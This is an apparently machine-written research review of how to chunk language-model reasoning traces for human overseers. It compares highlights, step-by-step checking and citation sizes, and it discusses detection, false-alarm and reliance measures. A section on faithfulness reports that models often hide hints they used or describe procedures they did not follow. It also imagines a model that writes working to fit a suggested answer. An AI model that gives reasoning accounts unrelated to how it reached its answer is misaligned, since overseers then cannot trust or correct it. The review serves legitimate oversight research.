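# Choosing the Unit of Explanation for Human Oversight of Language Model Reasoning

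## What is a unit of explanation, and how is its usefulness measured?

A large language model is a program that generates text one small piece at a time. Many now write out intermediate steps before they answer a question, which researchers call a reasoning trace, or chain-of-thought. Writing the trace tends to make answers to multi-step problems more accurate, and it gives people something to inspect. Human oversight here means that a person reads some of the trace and decides whether to accept the answer, reject it or look further.

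The unit of explanation is the size and kind of piece in which an overseer sees a model's reasoning, such as marked words, numbered sentences, a diagram of the argument, a plan or a summary. Somebody has to choose this unit because reasoning traces can be too long to read in full for every answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, split the traces of small open models at every blank line. They got dozens of steps per trace, sometimes over a hundred, with the models' "thinking mode" off, and hundreds, sometimes over a thousand, with it on.

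In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) asked what the basic units of a machine-learning explanation are and called them cognitive chunks. They expected the right chunks to depend on the task, the time available and the reader's expertise. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) found in experiments with people that adding newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeating variables did. The kind of unit therefore matters, and word count is a poor guide to how hard an explanation is to use.

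### One error at every level

The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides a model's work into the query (everything the model receives), the trace and the answer. To score a trace, researchers usually cut it into steps, most simply at sentence ends or blank lines. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that these rules produce steps of inconsistent size, because the layout of a trace depends on the text used to train the model. Some researchers therefore ask another language model to find the boundaries. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) uses the sentence as its unit, while Du and colleagues cut at blank lines, so each of their steps can contain several sentences. A percentage of steps in one paper is therefore not directly comparable with one in another.

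An invented problem shows how the units differ. A clinic has three nurses. Each nurse on duty sees 8 patients in the morning and 6 in the afternoon, but one is absent in the afternoon. How many patients do they see in the day? The correct total is 3 × 8 + 2 × 6 = 36. A model writes, "In the morning they see 3 × 8 = 24 patients. In the afternoon they see 3 × 6 = 18 patients. The total is 42."

| Unit | What the reader sees | What a check of that unit turns up |
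|---|---|---|
| Token (a word or part of one) | The "3" in "3 × 6", marked | The wrong number, for a reader who asks what it counts |
| Span (a few consecutive words) | "3 × 6 = 18" | Nothing; the multiplication is right |
| Sentence | "In the afternoon they see 3 × 6 = 18 patients." | A false claim, for a reader who goes back to the question |
| Argument step (a conclusion with its premises) | Three nurses work in the afternoon; each sees six patients; so they see 18 | A premise that contradicts the question |
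| Plan | Work out the morning, work out the afternoon, add | Nothing; the plan is sound |
| Summary | "They see 24 patients in the morning and 18 in the afternoon, 42 in all." | A wrong total, with no trace of where it came from |

The plan and every calculation are correct, but the model relied on the false, unwritten premise that three nurses work in the afternoon. Only the argument step makes that premise explicit.

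Lee and Hockenmaier's criteria can be used to name what went wrong. They cover whether a step agrees with the query (groundedness), whether it contains a logical or arithmetical error (validity), whether earlier steps supply what it needs (coherence) and whether it helps to reach the right answer (utility). The step "3 × 6 = 18" is valid but ungrounded, so a reader who thinks checking the reasoning means checking the arithmetic will accept it.

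Another difficulty arises at the token level. The "3" is wrong, but so are the "18" and the "42", since both follow from it. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) instructs a judging model to pick the tokens that make the step wrong by themselves and ignore those whose error comes from earlier tokens. Any study that asks people to point at a mistake needs some such rule, or a reader who points at "42" will count as right in one experiment and wrong in another.

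The table leaves out a drawback of the argument step. Someone has to supply the missing premise, and in current systems that is usually a language model. If it reads the question correctly and writes "two nurses work in the afternoon", the reader gets a tidy argument for a total the first model never gave, but if it writes "the nurses work in the afternoon", the error is hidden again. Displays can also nest one unit inside another. In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built argument maps, diagrams in which boxes hold claims and arrows show support or objection. Where possible, they shortened the text in each box to a subject, a relation and an object, and readers could hover over it to see the full sentence. Such a map is an argument-sized unit made of span-sized ones, and its success or failure could come from either.

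### Shown, judged, altered

Papers often speak of "the unit" as if there were one. There are at least three separate decisions.

The displayed unit is what appears on the reader's screen, and it need not be a piece of the reasoning trace. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compares six formats and distinguishes the reasoning trace from the reasoning representation, which is the form in which a person sees the trace.

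The judged unit is what the reader must give a verdict on. It can be larger than the displayed unit, as when someone sees a few highlighted numbers and must accept or reject the whole answer. It can also be smaller, as when someone sees a full page and must identify the one bad sentence. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) showed each participant a complete chain of moral reasoning about an image and asked only whether it contained a factual or logical error. A participant who answered "yes" for the wrong reason could still be marked correct. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) asked for a verdict on the whole solution to a school mathematics problem, and asked participants who judged it incorrect to identify the faulty step.

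The altered unit is what a researcher deletes, replaces or resamples in order to see whether the model's later text changes. Readers need not be involved. (Both Park and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues also used edited traces, but there the edits planted errors for people to find. Planting an error tests the reader and reveals nothing about what the model used.)

All three decisions appear in an experiment in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025). Participants saw a problem and the model's reasoning up to a target sentence, and were asked to pick which of four marked earlier sentences would change the target if removed. To find the right answer, the researchers had deleted earlier sentences one at a time, leaving the rest unchanged, and had the model rewrite the target sentence. The display was therefore a partial trace, the judgement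 concerned a link between two sentences, and the alteration removed one sentence. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

The participants could not predict the effect of a deletion, but they may still have followed the arithmetic. These are different judgements about the same displayed unit, so the result does not show that people cannot follow reasoning sentence by sentence.

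In the clinic problem, the argument step is the best unit for exposing the error, but a researcher cannot delete the premise "three nurses work in the afternoon" because it does not appear in the trace. The researcher can delete the afternoon sentence, but the model may misread the question in the same way and write the sentence again. An unchanged total of 42 would then be weak evidence that the sentence had no effect on the answer.

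### Measures, and how accuracy misleads

Suppose a reader judges a set of traces, some flawed and some sound. Six measures cover most of what experimenters report.

- Detection rate = flawed traces the reader flags ÷ all flawed traces in the test
- False-alarm rate = sound traces the reader flags ÷ all sound traces in the test
- Localisation accuracy = flawed traces in which the reader names the faulty step ÷ all flawed traces in the test
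- Over-reliance = wrong answers the reader accepts ÷ all wrong answers in the test
- Under-reliance = right answers the reader rejects ÷ all right answers in the test
- Time per item = total time spent judging ÷ number of items judged

The list omits accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, because it depends on the mix of items as much as on the reader. For example, suppose two hypothetical readers judge a test of 100 traces, 90 flawed and 10 sound.

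| | Reader A flags everything | Reader B reads with care |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed traces flagged, of 90 | 90 | 76 |
| Sound traces flagged, of 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Detection rate | 100% | 84% |
| False-alarm rate | 100% | 10% |

Reader A is more accurate without having read any of the traces. If the mix is reversed, to 10 flawed traces and 90 sound ones, and both readers judge as before, Reader A's accuracy is 10% and the other reader's is 89%.

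Zhou and colleagues' study used a 90-to-10 mix, with each of its 125 participants judging nine erroneous solutions and one correct one. Average accuracy ranged from 73.5% for plain text to 85.6% for the best interactive display, so a participant who pressed "incorrect" every time would have scored 90% and beaten the average for every format. The design also provides very little evidence about false alarms, because each participant judged only one correct solution, which gives about 31 such judgments per format if the groups were even.

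Much of this experiment is still informative because it tests localisation. Reader A still has to name a step, and in solutions of four to seven steps a blind guess is right between a seventh and a quarter of the time. Participants named the right step in 66.1% of cases with plain text and 85.2% with the best display, and both rates are too high to be explained by guessing.

Localisation accuracy can also mislead, however. First, it depends on the denominator. If Reader B flags 76 of the 90 flawed traces and names the right step in 60, localisation accuracy is 67% of all flawed traces, or 79% of those flagged. The second figure is higher because it excludes the flawed traces the reader missed. The second problem matters more when comparing units, because readers are more likely to guess the right location when the units are larger. A guess between the two halves of a plan is right half the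 time, while a guess among seven sentences is right one time in seven. A display can therefore raise localisation accuracy just by offering fewer locations to choose from.

Detection rates should be reported with the false-alarm rate for a similar reason. In Park and colleagues' experiment, 39.4% of participants flagged chains from which the researchers had removed a critical premise or inference. But 15.5% flagged chains with nothing wrong in them, so some of the 39.4% must reflect general suspicion. Psychologists often combine the two rates into one index of sensitivity, d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means no ability to tell flawed chains from sound ones. Participants flagged contradictions more often, at 69.0%, and the group figures give a d′ of about 1.5 for contradictions and 0.75 for omissions.

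In many experiments, every flawed trace ends in a wrong answer and flagging counts as rejecting, so over-reliance equals one minus the detection rate. This equality can fail when the trace and the answer differ in correctness. If the model had written "3 × 6 = 12" in the afternoon sentence, two mistakes would cancel and the total would be 36, which is correct. A reader who accepts that answer has missed an error in the trace but has not over-relied on the model. Correct answers with flawed traces are common on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics on which traces with correct answers but invalid steps reached 51.8%. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) therefore asks researchers to evaluate the correctness of the outcome and the trace separately, especially where someone will reuse the intermediate steps, as in teaching or debugging.

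Researchers who study reliance don't agree on the formula. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, most of which had people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then revise if they wished. Imagine a participant who works out 42 for the clinic, sees that the model also has 42, and keeps it. On what the review calls the traditional view that is over-reliance, since the final answer follows wrong advice. A newer view leaves the case out, because the advice changed nothing, and counts only cases where the person's first answer and the advice differ in correctness. It uses two ratios:

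- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice
- Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

The newer view better isolates the effect of the advice, but it requires an answer given before seeing the advice, and an overseer reading a thousand-step trace will often have none. The simple ratios are then the practical choice, provided that studies report both over-reliance and under-reliance. An interface that makes people suspicious of everything lowers over-reliance but raises under-reliance. Of the 22 experiments, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats both as parts of appropriate reliance and distinguishes them from descriptive measures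 such as the switch fraction, which is how often people change their answer to match the advice. A high switch fraction is good or bad depending on whether the advice was right.

Time per item is the simplest measure and the easiest to overinterpret. Zhou and colleagues recorded averages of 57.9 seconds for their fastest display and 64.7 seconds for plain text, with standard deviations around 41 seconds, and no two formats differed significantly. Reader A is also the fastest reader, so speed means little without error rates.

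### Legible is not the same as faithful

All of these measures concern whether a person reaches the right verdict. None of them tests whether the text describes what the model did.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Either can occur without the other. Legibility is a more modest property than plausibility. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score it from 0 for gibberish to 4 for text that is easy to follow and in the language of the prompt. Confused or mistaken reasoning can still get a 4. They separately score coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to arrive at the same output. A trace in a language the reader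 doesn't know can have full coverage but no legibility. Five models from 2025 each averaged above 97% of the maximum for legibility. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the grading, and a repeat with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave similar scores, but both graders were among the five models tested. Emmons and colleagues do not offer these results as evidence of faithfulness. They think nobody can yet measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can read a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the text.

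The word "faithfulness" is also ambiguous. Lee and Hockenmaier found that in their field it most often means consistency with the query and the earlier steps. The clinic trace is unfaithful in that sense because it contradicts the question. But the sense that matters for oversight is whether the text reflects what produced the answer. The trace may be perfectly faithful in this sense, because the model may really have lost track of the absent nurse and multiplied by three.

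The model may not have reached its answer through the steps it wrote. Suppose the prompt had also included the remark "a colleague gets 42", and the model had used that number and written working to fit. The trace could be identical, word for word. A reader could not then tell the two cases apart by reading the trace more carefully or dividing it into better units.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that a model's stated reasoning can omit or misdescribe how it reached its answer. In one set of tests it cites, researchers put an answer into the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The paper also reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table, but described carrying digits when asked how it had done the sum. Haiku gave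 that explanation after answering, so it was not a trace written on the way to the answer. The paper notes that other researchers warn that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

Barez and colleagues' definition of a faithful trace has four parts. The steps must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning, nothing causally critical may be missing, and the reasoning must be sound. The last part fits badly with the others because a model can reason wrongly and report that reasoning accurately, as in the charitable reading of the clinic trace. They concede that soundness is not a strict requirement, and it seems better left to the person checking the answer.

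A reasoning trace can still help produce an answer even if it doesn't describe how the model computed it. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning text is an important part of the process leading to the answer, and that people can sometimes read it as a series of logical steps, but that it is not a faithful explanation of the computation. This last claim goes further than Barez and colleagues' evidence, which shows that traces often fail as faithful explanations but doesn't rule out that some succeed. Causal tests find that steps that look similar can differ greatly in their effect. In one trace reported by Du and colleagues, one self-check left the chance of the final answer unchanged, while another raised it from about 52% to 94%.

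An overseer checking an answer therefore need not worry much about where the explanation came from. Given the premises "two nurses work in the afternoon" and "each sees six patients", the overseer can compare them with the question and reject the answer 42, even if the model never represented either premise. A rewritten trace, an argument map by a second model or a worked solution from a textbook would also work, as long as the reader can test each premise against the question. The display needs to highlight the claims most likely to be wrong and direct the reader to the source.

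An overseer asking what drove the model needs the original trace. Rewriting it for clarity may remove the sentence that mattered, and adding an unstated premise may credit the model with a thought it did not have. The overseer also needs someone to change parts of the trace or prompt and rerun the model to see whether the output changes.

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) gave participants three diagnostic tasks: judge whether a solution is correct, locate the error, and explain why it occurred. In the clinic example, a reader can tell from the text alone that 42 is wrong and that the error is in the afternoon sentence. "It ignored the absence" describes the mistake well enough to correct the total, but it doesn't establish the cause. The model may have overlooked the absent nurse, or it may have noticed the absence and followed a colleague's number instead. To find out which, someone would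 have to remove the colleague's remark from the prompt and check whether the model still answers 42.

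## Do highlighted words and phrases help people find errors?

Highlighting keeps a model's wording but changes where the reader looks first. Its value depends on how the highlighted words are chosen, and the methods for choosing them measure different things.

One method starts from token probability. A language model assigns a probability to each token it could write next, and a display can mark the tokens that had a low one. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment on how finely to show people a model's uncertainty, turns these probabilities into a score for each word:

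uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability of the word's tokens)

Darker red means a higher score, and readers can set a threshold so that only words above it stand out. Averaging makes the display easier to read but can hide a low-probability token within a word. If a word has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, the middle token alone would score 0.6, but the word scores 0.31.

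Another method highlights the tokens that people are likely to edit. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) recorded which tokens programmers changed in faulty code, then marked those tokens for other programmers. Attribution software removes parts of the prompt and measures how much the model's answer changes. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of this kind. Source links connect a phrase in the output to the passage it is supposed to be based on. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) prompted models to repeat the question with tags around its key facts, then to tag the places in the answer that use those facts. Software turns the tags into coloured highlights.

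Edit prediction is the only one of these methods that is designed to find mistakes directly. A low probability means the model had other plausible ways to continue, a high attribution score means a passage influenced the answer, and a link gives the claimed source. A reader who treats any of these three as a sign of error, or of its absence, is making an extra assumption.

### Improbable words and wrong words

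Vasconcelos and colleagues tested highlights on code generated in June 2022 by Codex, an OpenAI model from an earlier generation of tools. Thirty programmers at a large technology company each repaired three short Python programs, with up to ten minutes for each. One program had no highlights, one highlighted low-probability tokens, and one highlighted the tokens that people were most likely to edit. To identify the likely edits, the researchers had nine other programmers repair the same programs, six per program, and highlighted whatever at least four of the six had changed. The researchers set the probability threshold at 0.694 so that both kinds of highlighting covered about the same amount of text.

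Participants took 8.6 minutes on average with edit-based highlights, 9.6 with probability highlights and 9.3 with none. The difference between the two kinds of highlight was statistically significant, but the difference between edit-based highlights and none was only marginally so (p = 0.066). The time limit probably shrank the second difference, because 70% of participants ran out of time in each of the other two conditions, compared with 44% with edit-based highlights. Counting participants who ran out of time, programs passed an average of 50% of their tests with edit-based highlights, 30% with probability highlights and 38% with none. These differences were not significant (p = 0.145), though a study of 30 people could easily miss a real effect. The time limit probably lowered all three pass rates, since on two of the three programs everyone who finished in time passed every test.

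Probability highlights hardly changed what people did. Participants left 73.9% of the highlighted tokens unchanged, compared with 76.8% of the same tokens when they weren't highlighted. Edit-based highlights had a much bigger effect, reducing the share of tokens left unchanged from 53.5% to 35.3%. People evidently don't follow a highlight just because it is there. One participant described the probability highlights as noise and ignored them.

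The edit-based highlights drew on repairs that six people had already made to the same program. An overseer would rarely have these, so the highlights are better treated as a best case than as a working method. Even so, they missed part of the repair in one program, where they marked only a stray zero. Deleting the zero was enough to pass the tests but left a rare input wrong. Three of the nine participants who saw this mark submitted the incomplete repair, as did three of ten with probability highlights and two of eleven with no highlights. There is therefore no sign that the mark made this mistake more common. Among participants who made the mistake, those with the edit-based mark submitted sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 and 7.5 minutes in the other two groups.

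Probability highlights failed because a token's probability depends on how many acceptable alternatives it has. Suppose a model is about to write "so" with probability 0.4, "therefore" with 0.35 or "hence" with 0.25. All three are correct, but each falls below the 0.694 threshold and would be highlighted. The same happens when a model names a new variable or picks one of several valid ways to write a function. In the experiment, the highlights marked correct keywords such as "class" and "return" but missed an incorrect function name.

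The reverse problem, a wrong token with a high probability, is worse for an overseer. *Confident but Wrong* (2026) measured this in Gemma 3 1B, a small model, as it corrected machine translations. Words that the model should have changed but left alone had an average probability of 0.95, the same as words it was right to leave alone. Its needless changes averaged 0.80 and its useful ones 0.81. No threshold on these probabilities would separate good decisions from bad ones well. This result comes from one small model on one task, and larger models' probabilities may be a better guide to their errors.

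*TokUR* (2025) offers some evidence in favour of uncertainty highlights for mathematics. In its worked examples, uncertainty was high at or near the token where a wrong final answer appeared. In one, it was high where the model reversed "9600 − 7200" into "7200 − 9600". These examples show that a highlight can land on an error, but not how often highlights land on something harmless, which determines whether readers keep noticing them. When the highlight is on the final answer, it gives readers a reason to distrust the total but doesn't show where the working went wrong.

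Better-placed highlights may not solve the problem either. *QE4PE* (2025) gave professional translation editors highlights over likely errors, some chosen by software and some by people. The human-made highlights brought only limited gains over the automatic ones, and editors did not notice a difference. The effect of highlights on speed and quality varied with the subject, the language and how fast the editor worked. One possible reason comes from participants in the coding experiment, who said a highlight showed them where to look but not whether to delete something, add something or rewrite the line.

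### Faster verdicts and more missed errors

The Highlighted Chain of Thought study tested highlighting in the reasoning itself. Nguyen and colleagues collected 120 tagged responses to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions, half of them correct and half incorrect. They made a plain version of each by removing the tags, so the wording was identical. Each of 63 students judged 10 responses, either all highlighted or all plain, with at most two minutes for each.

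Readers with highlights took an average of 47.3 seconds per response, about a quarter less than the 62.4 seconds for readers of plain text. When the model's answer was correct, readers with highlights judged it correctly 84.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for plain text. When the answer was incorrect, their accuracy was 54.8%, compared with 72.2%. Under-reliance was therefore lower with highlights, and over-reliance was higher.

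So the extra speed came with more missed errors. The loss of accuracy on incorrect answers is also better established than the gain on correct ones. If the spreads the paper reports are standard deviations across readers, and the two groups were about equal in size, the loss is about 2.6 standard errors and the gain about 0.9. Part of the change was that readers became more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. But the sensitivity index d′, calculated from the group averages, also drops from about 1.4 to 1.1, which suggests that readers became somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

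These comparisons are weakened by the scoring, because the researchers recorded a verdict of "incorrect" whenever a reader ran out of time. Readers of plain text were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. Each timeout counted as a caught error when the answer was wrong and as a false alarm when the answer was right. The scoring rule could therefore have produced part of both differences, and how much depends on how many readers timed out.

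Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still help overall, because models are usually right. They estimate a reader's accuracy on a whole dataset as

P = M × H₁ + (1 − M) × H₂

where M is the share of questions the model answers correctly, H₁ is the reader's accuracy on its correct answers and H₂ is the reader's accuracy on its incorrect ones. Across 17 datasets, they find an average gain from highlights of about 3 percentage points. With their figures, highlights come out ahead whenever the model is right more than about 75% of the time. For a model that is right 90% of the time, 1,000 answers would divide as follows.

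| | Plain text | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected, of 900 | 191 | 140 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 100 | 28 | 45 |
| Verdicts that are correct | 78.2% | 81.5% |

Highlights improve accuracy under these assumptions, but accuracy has the weakness described earlier, that accepting every answer unread would score 90%. If the overseer's purpose is to stop wrong answers, the second row matters most, and it shows that people let through 17 more wrong answers with highlights than without. The calculation also assumes that people would read the same way when one answer in ten is wrong as they did when half were.

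When readers accepted wrong answers, the highlights seem to have misled them by drawing attention away from the evidence that would have exposed the mistake. One question asked how many field goals a kicker made in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The passage mentioned two together and a third, which ended the game, two sentences later. The model answered "two" and did not highlight the third. The same model solves the problem and chooses which facts to highlight, so a fact it overlooks in its reasoning is likely to go unhighlighted too.

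### Letting the reader choose the unit

A tool can let users choose the size of the marked unit. In CafGa, they can start with words, sentences or paragraphs and then isolate any phrase as its own unit. CafGa removes random sets of these units from the prompt, asks the model for ten responses to each shortened version and counts how many give the answer under study. It then uses a regression to estimate each unit's Shapley value, which is the unit's average effect on the chance of that answer across every order in which the units could be added. A heat map displays the values.

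Boyle and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which GPT-4o mini had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant. It correctly said no, because the restaurant served only steak tartare and the customer disliked raw meat. When the tool scored whole sentences, the two relevant ones scored highest, but the user could not tell whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the only dish. The user therefore separated phrases such as "only dish" and ran the analysis again. These smaller units scored highly, and the explanation's fidelity rose from 0.77 to 0.96. Fidelity here measures how quickly the model's answer changes as the tool deletes the highest-scoring text, and how quickly it returns as the tool restores that text.

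In the user study, ten people, six of them with machine-learning experience, used the tool to make explanations. Four other experts then compared ten sets of three explanations, each with one made by a person using the tool and one from each of two automatic methods. They chose the human-made explanation as the most helpful 64% of the time, and the automatic ones 28% and 8% of the time. Participants without machine-learning experience found the tool hard to use, rating its ease of use 3.0 out of 7, while those with experience rated it 5.0. But the participants without experience gave it 6.3 for helping them understand the model.

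The judges chose the explanation that they felt best informed them, which is evidence that people like units that follow the meaning of a text. Nobody scored the judges' ability to detect a wrong answer, so the result doesn't show that such units help people find errors. Letting users set the units also carries a risk of confirmation bias, since someone who expects a phrase to matter can keep dividing the text differently until the phrase appears to matter. The fidelity score is meant to guard against this.

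### How much text should a citation cover?

Designers of systems that cite documents must also choose a unit size, and many have chosen single sentences, reasoning that short citations are easier to check. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how this choice affects the citations. They divided documents into units of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and had four models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, answer 585 questions and cite the units that supported each statement. The models received the whole document each time. Because larger units contain more text, the researchers compared only statements whose citations totaled a similar number of sentences.

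The attribution quality score combined precision, the share of cited units that were relevant, with recall, how well all the cited text together supported the statement. In all 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text, the best unit was larger than the smallest available, and in 12 of them it was four to eight sentences. Moving from the smallest unit to the best one raised the score by between 2% and 97%, with a median of 40%. For example, when Llama 70B cited between 8 and 15 sentences, its score rose from 0.37 with single sentences to 0.67 with eight-sentence units. The correctness of the answers barely changed.

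The best size varied with the task. Summaries of government reports did best with 16-sentence units, and questions that required combining facts from different places did best with four-sentence units. The paper's explanation is that a claim often depends on several sentences at once. For example, one sentence may name a person and the next may state a relationship, so citing only the first does not support the claim.

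However, some of the improvement may come from the scoring, which counts a unit as relevant if any part of it is. This makes high precision easier to achieve with larger units. Wang and colleagues reply that recall, which doesn't have this bias, usually falls at the largest sizes. That is a good argument that very large units are harmful, but a weaker one about the smallest units, where the paper identifies low precision as the main problem.

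The researchers also acknowledge that they did not measure how easily people can check citations of different sizes, but they offer some relevant evidence. When models had to cite single sentences and cited between 8 and 15 of them, they gave about nine separate sentences per statement, and only 30% to 39% were relevant, so a reader would have to find nine sentences and discard most of them. While annotating 200 statements, the researchers often had to read beyond the cited text when units were one or two sentences long. When units were 16 or more sentences long, most of the work was finding the relevant part. They describe this as an impression and call the trade-off an open question.

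### When links help people check

Other studies have measured how well people check text, but none compared a range of citation sizes, and their results conflict. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) reports the most favourable results. It placed AI-written summaries beside patients' medical notes and linked phrases in the summaries to passages in the notes. For example, hovering over "an abnormal heart sound" highlighted the clinician's abbreviated description of it. Twenty people completed the study. On questions about summaries that contained invented or contradictory content, they answered 70% correctly with links and 12.5% without, and took 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. On summaries that experts had verified, the improvement from 75% to 90% was not significant.

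By contrast, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, found that linking numbers to their sources saved time but didn't help people find errors. Their models wrote summaries of basketball games with references to fields in a table of statistics, and software filled in the values. Readers could hover over a number to see its source. The researchers planted errors by swapping one reference for another with a slightly different value. Sixty people judged summaries with and without links. They were 20% faster with links and felt slightly more confident, but were equally likely to identify errors with or without them.

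The results probably differ because different obstacles stopped people from finding errors without links. Anyone can look up a number in a table, so links to the table mainly save searching. Many patients can't match a plain-language summary to a doctor's shorthand, so links to the notes supply knowledge they lack. Questions in the medical study also led readers towards the faulty content. An overseer usually has no such guidance and has to decide which of many links to follow.

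Studies of two later tools for checking AI answers against web pages show why average speed can mislead. With *PageGuide* (2026), which highlights evidence on the page, average checking time fell from 73 to 67 seconds, but for incorrect answers it barely changed (76 and 77 seconds). The time saved was mostly on confirming correct answers. Participants who used *HANSEL* (2026) to check answers from web-browsing agents reported less effort than with a baseline, but its time analysis covers only the 88 trials in which participants submitted a correct answer, so it leaves out any errors they missed.

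The order of the evidence can matter as well as its size. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) compared sentences ranked by usefulness with a set of sentences that a model had selected. People successfully verified 94% of claims with the ranking and 74% with the selected set. They also read fewer sentences with the ranking, an average of 2.5 instead of 3.9. Both conditions used sentences as the unit, so the gain came from putting the most useful ones first.

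Links can also be wrong. When clinicians checked 159 links from the medical study's software, 129 were completely correct, 18 had small differences in meaning and 12 were wrong. A wrong link can make an unsupported claim look supported, and Torroba Hennigen and colleagues point out that a correct link can do the same if the words around it are false. For example, the number of points in a sentence may come straight from the table even though the table doesn't support the claim built around it.

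### Errors that lie between the marks

These results fit a general account in which small units direct attention but leave the reader to work out how the marked parts relate. But a source link does show how one claim relates to one passage, which is enough to expose a direct contradiction. In the medical study, one summary reported new tests for blood pressure, and the link led to a note that the condition was stable and treatment should continue. Readers have more difficulty when the error concerns how several claims combine.

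Attribution scores show the limitation exactly. Take two facts from the restaurant example: tartare is the only dish, and the customer dislikes raw meat. Imagine one model that says no only when both facts are present. Imagine another that says no half the time when it sees either fact alone, and always when it sees both. Only the first model needs to combine the facts. But the Shapley value of each fact is 0.5 for both models:

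- First model: (0 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5
- Second model: (0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.5

The two numbers in each bracket are the effects of adding the fact first and adding it second. The heat maps would be identical even though the test results differ. To tell the models apart, someone would have to delete one fact and see whether the chance of a "no" falls to zero or to a half.

Source links have a similar weakness. In the clinic problem, a tag could correctly link the "3" in "3 × 6" to the three nurses in the question and make the mistake look well supported. Nguyen and colleagues report a real case. A man with ¥90 needs ¥420 for a festival, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The model calculated the club's share as ¥84 but subtracted only the man's ¥90, so it answered ¥330 instead of ¥246. It had highlighted the right facts, and readers accepted the answer. The error was a missing subtraction,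 so there was no text to highlight.

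## Can people check reasoning one step at a time?

In the festival problem, the model left out a subtraction, so there were no words to highlight. Readers have a better chance of catching the error when they judge each step, because the line that subtracts only the man's ¥90 is wrong as a whole, even though every number in it is right. Researchers have collected more than a million human verdicts on single steps, mostly to train other models. These verdicts show how well careful people can judge a step, though that depends on what counts as a step.

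### Where a step ends

*TRACES* (2026), which labels reasoning steps so that a model can stop early, lists the usual ways of dividing a trace into steps and finds no consensus on what a step is. Dividing at the end of each sentence often splits a single move in a mathematical argument, while dividing at blank lines keeps the move together only if the model doesn't put a blank line in the middle of it.

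*Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites a large OpenAI dataset, in which people labelled steps separated by line breaks, to justify dividing reasoning at paragraph breaks, though it notes that few studies have directly tested rules for dividing reasoning. The dataset supports this choice less than it seems to, because OpenAI had first trained its model to write solutions in that format. In *ProcessBench*, a set of mathematics solutions from other models in which experts marked the errors, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that blank lines broke some solutions into short, incomplete pieces and left others as long paragraphs with several inferences in each.

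Zheng and colleagues therefore had a language model insert new breaks. The model was supposed to leave the wording alone but changed it in just under 0.5% of cases, and they dropped any solution whose final answer had changed. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) raises a further objection, that a model asked to divide the same long trace twice may divide it in different places. In *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026), software splits the text at every sentence end and line break, and the model decides only which of those points end a step, so it cannot change the wording.

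A method that takes less compute splits the reasoning at words that tend to open a new step, such as "now". *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tried this on 545 traces from a small model, averaging 62 steps each. About 91.5% of the steps matched those found by a language model, and nearly all the rest were too long. The method therefore imitates a language model's splits well, but no people judged where the steps end in this comparison.

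How a solution is divided into steps changes the results even when the reasoning stays the same. Suppose a solution makes twelve claims and one is false. The share of correct steps is 92% with one claim per step and 67% with four. A reader who identifies the faulty step has found the false claim in the first case, but still has four claims to search in the second. If the steps are too small, the error may not appear in any of them. For example, if "In the afternoon" and "3 × 6 = 18" become separate steps in the clinic problem, the first makes no claim and the second is correct arithmetic, so neither is wrong.

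### Steps with nothing to check

Many sentences in a trace only announce a next step or reflect on an earlier one, such as "Let me try another approach" or "Wait, I should double-check that". Readers can't sensibly judge whether such sentences are correct.

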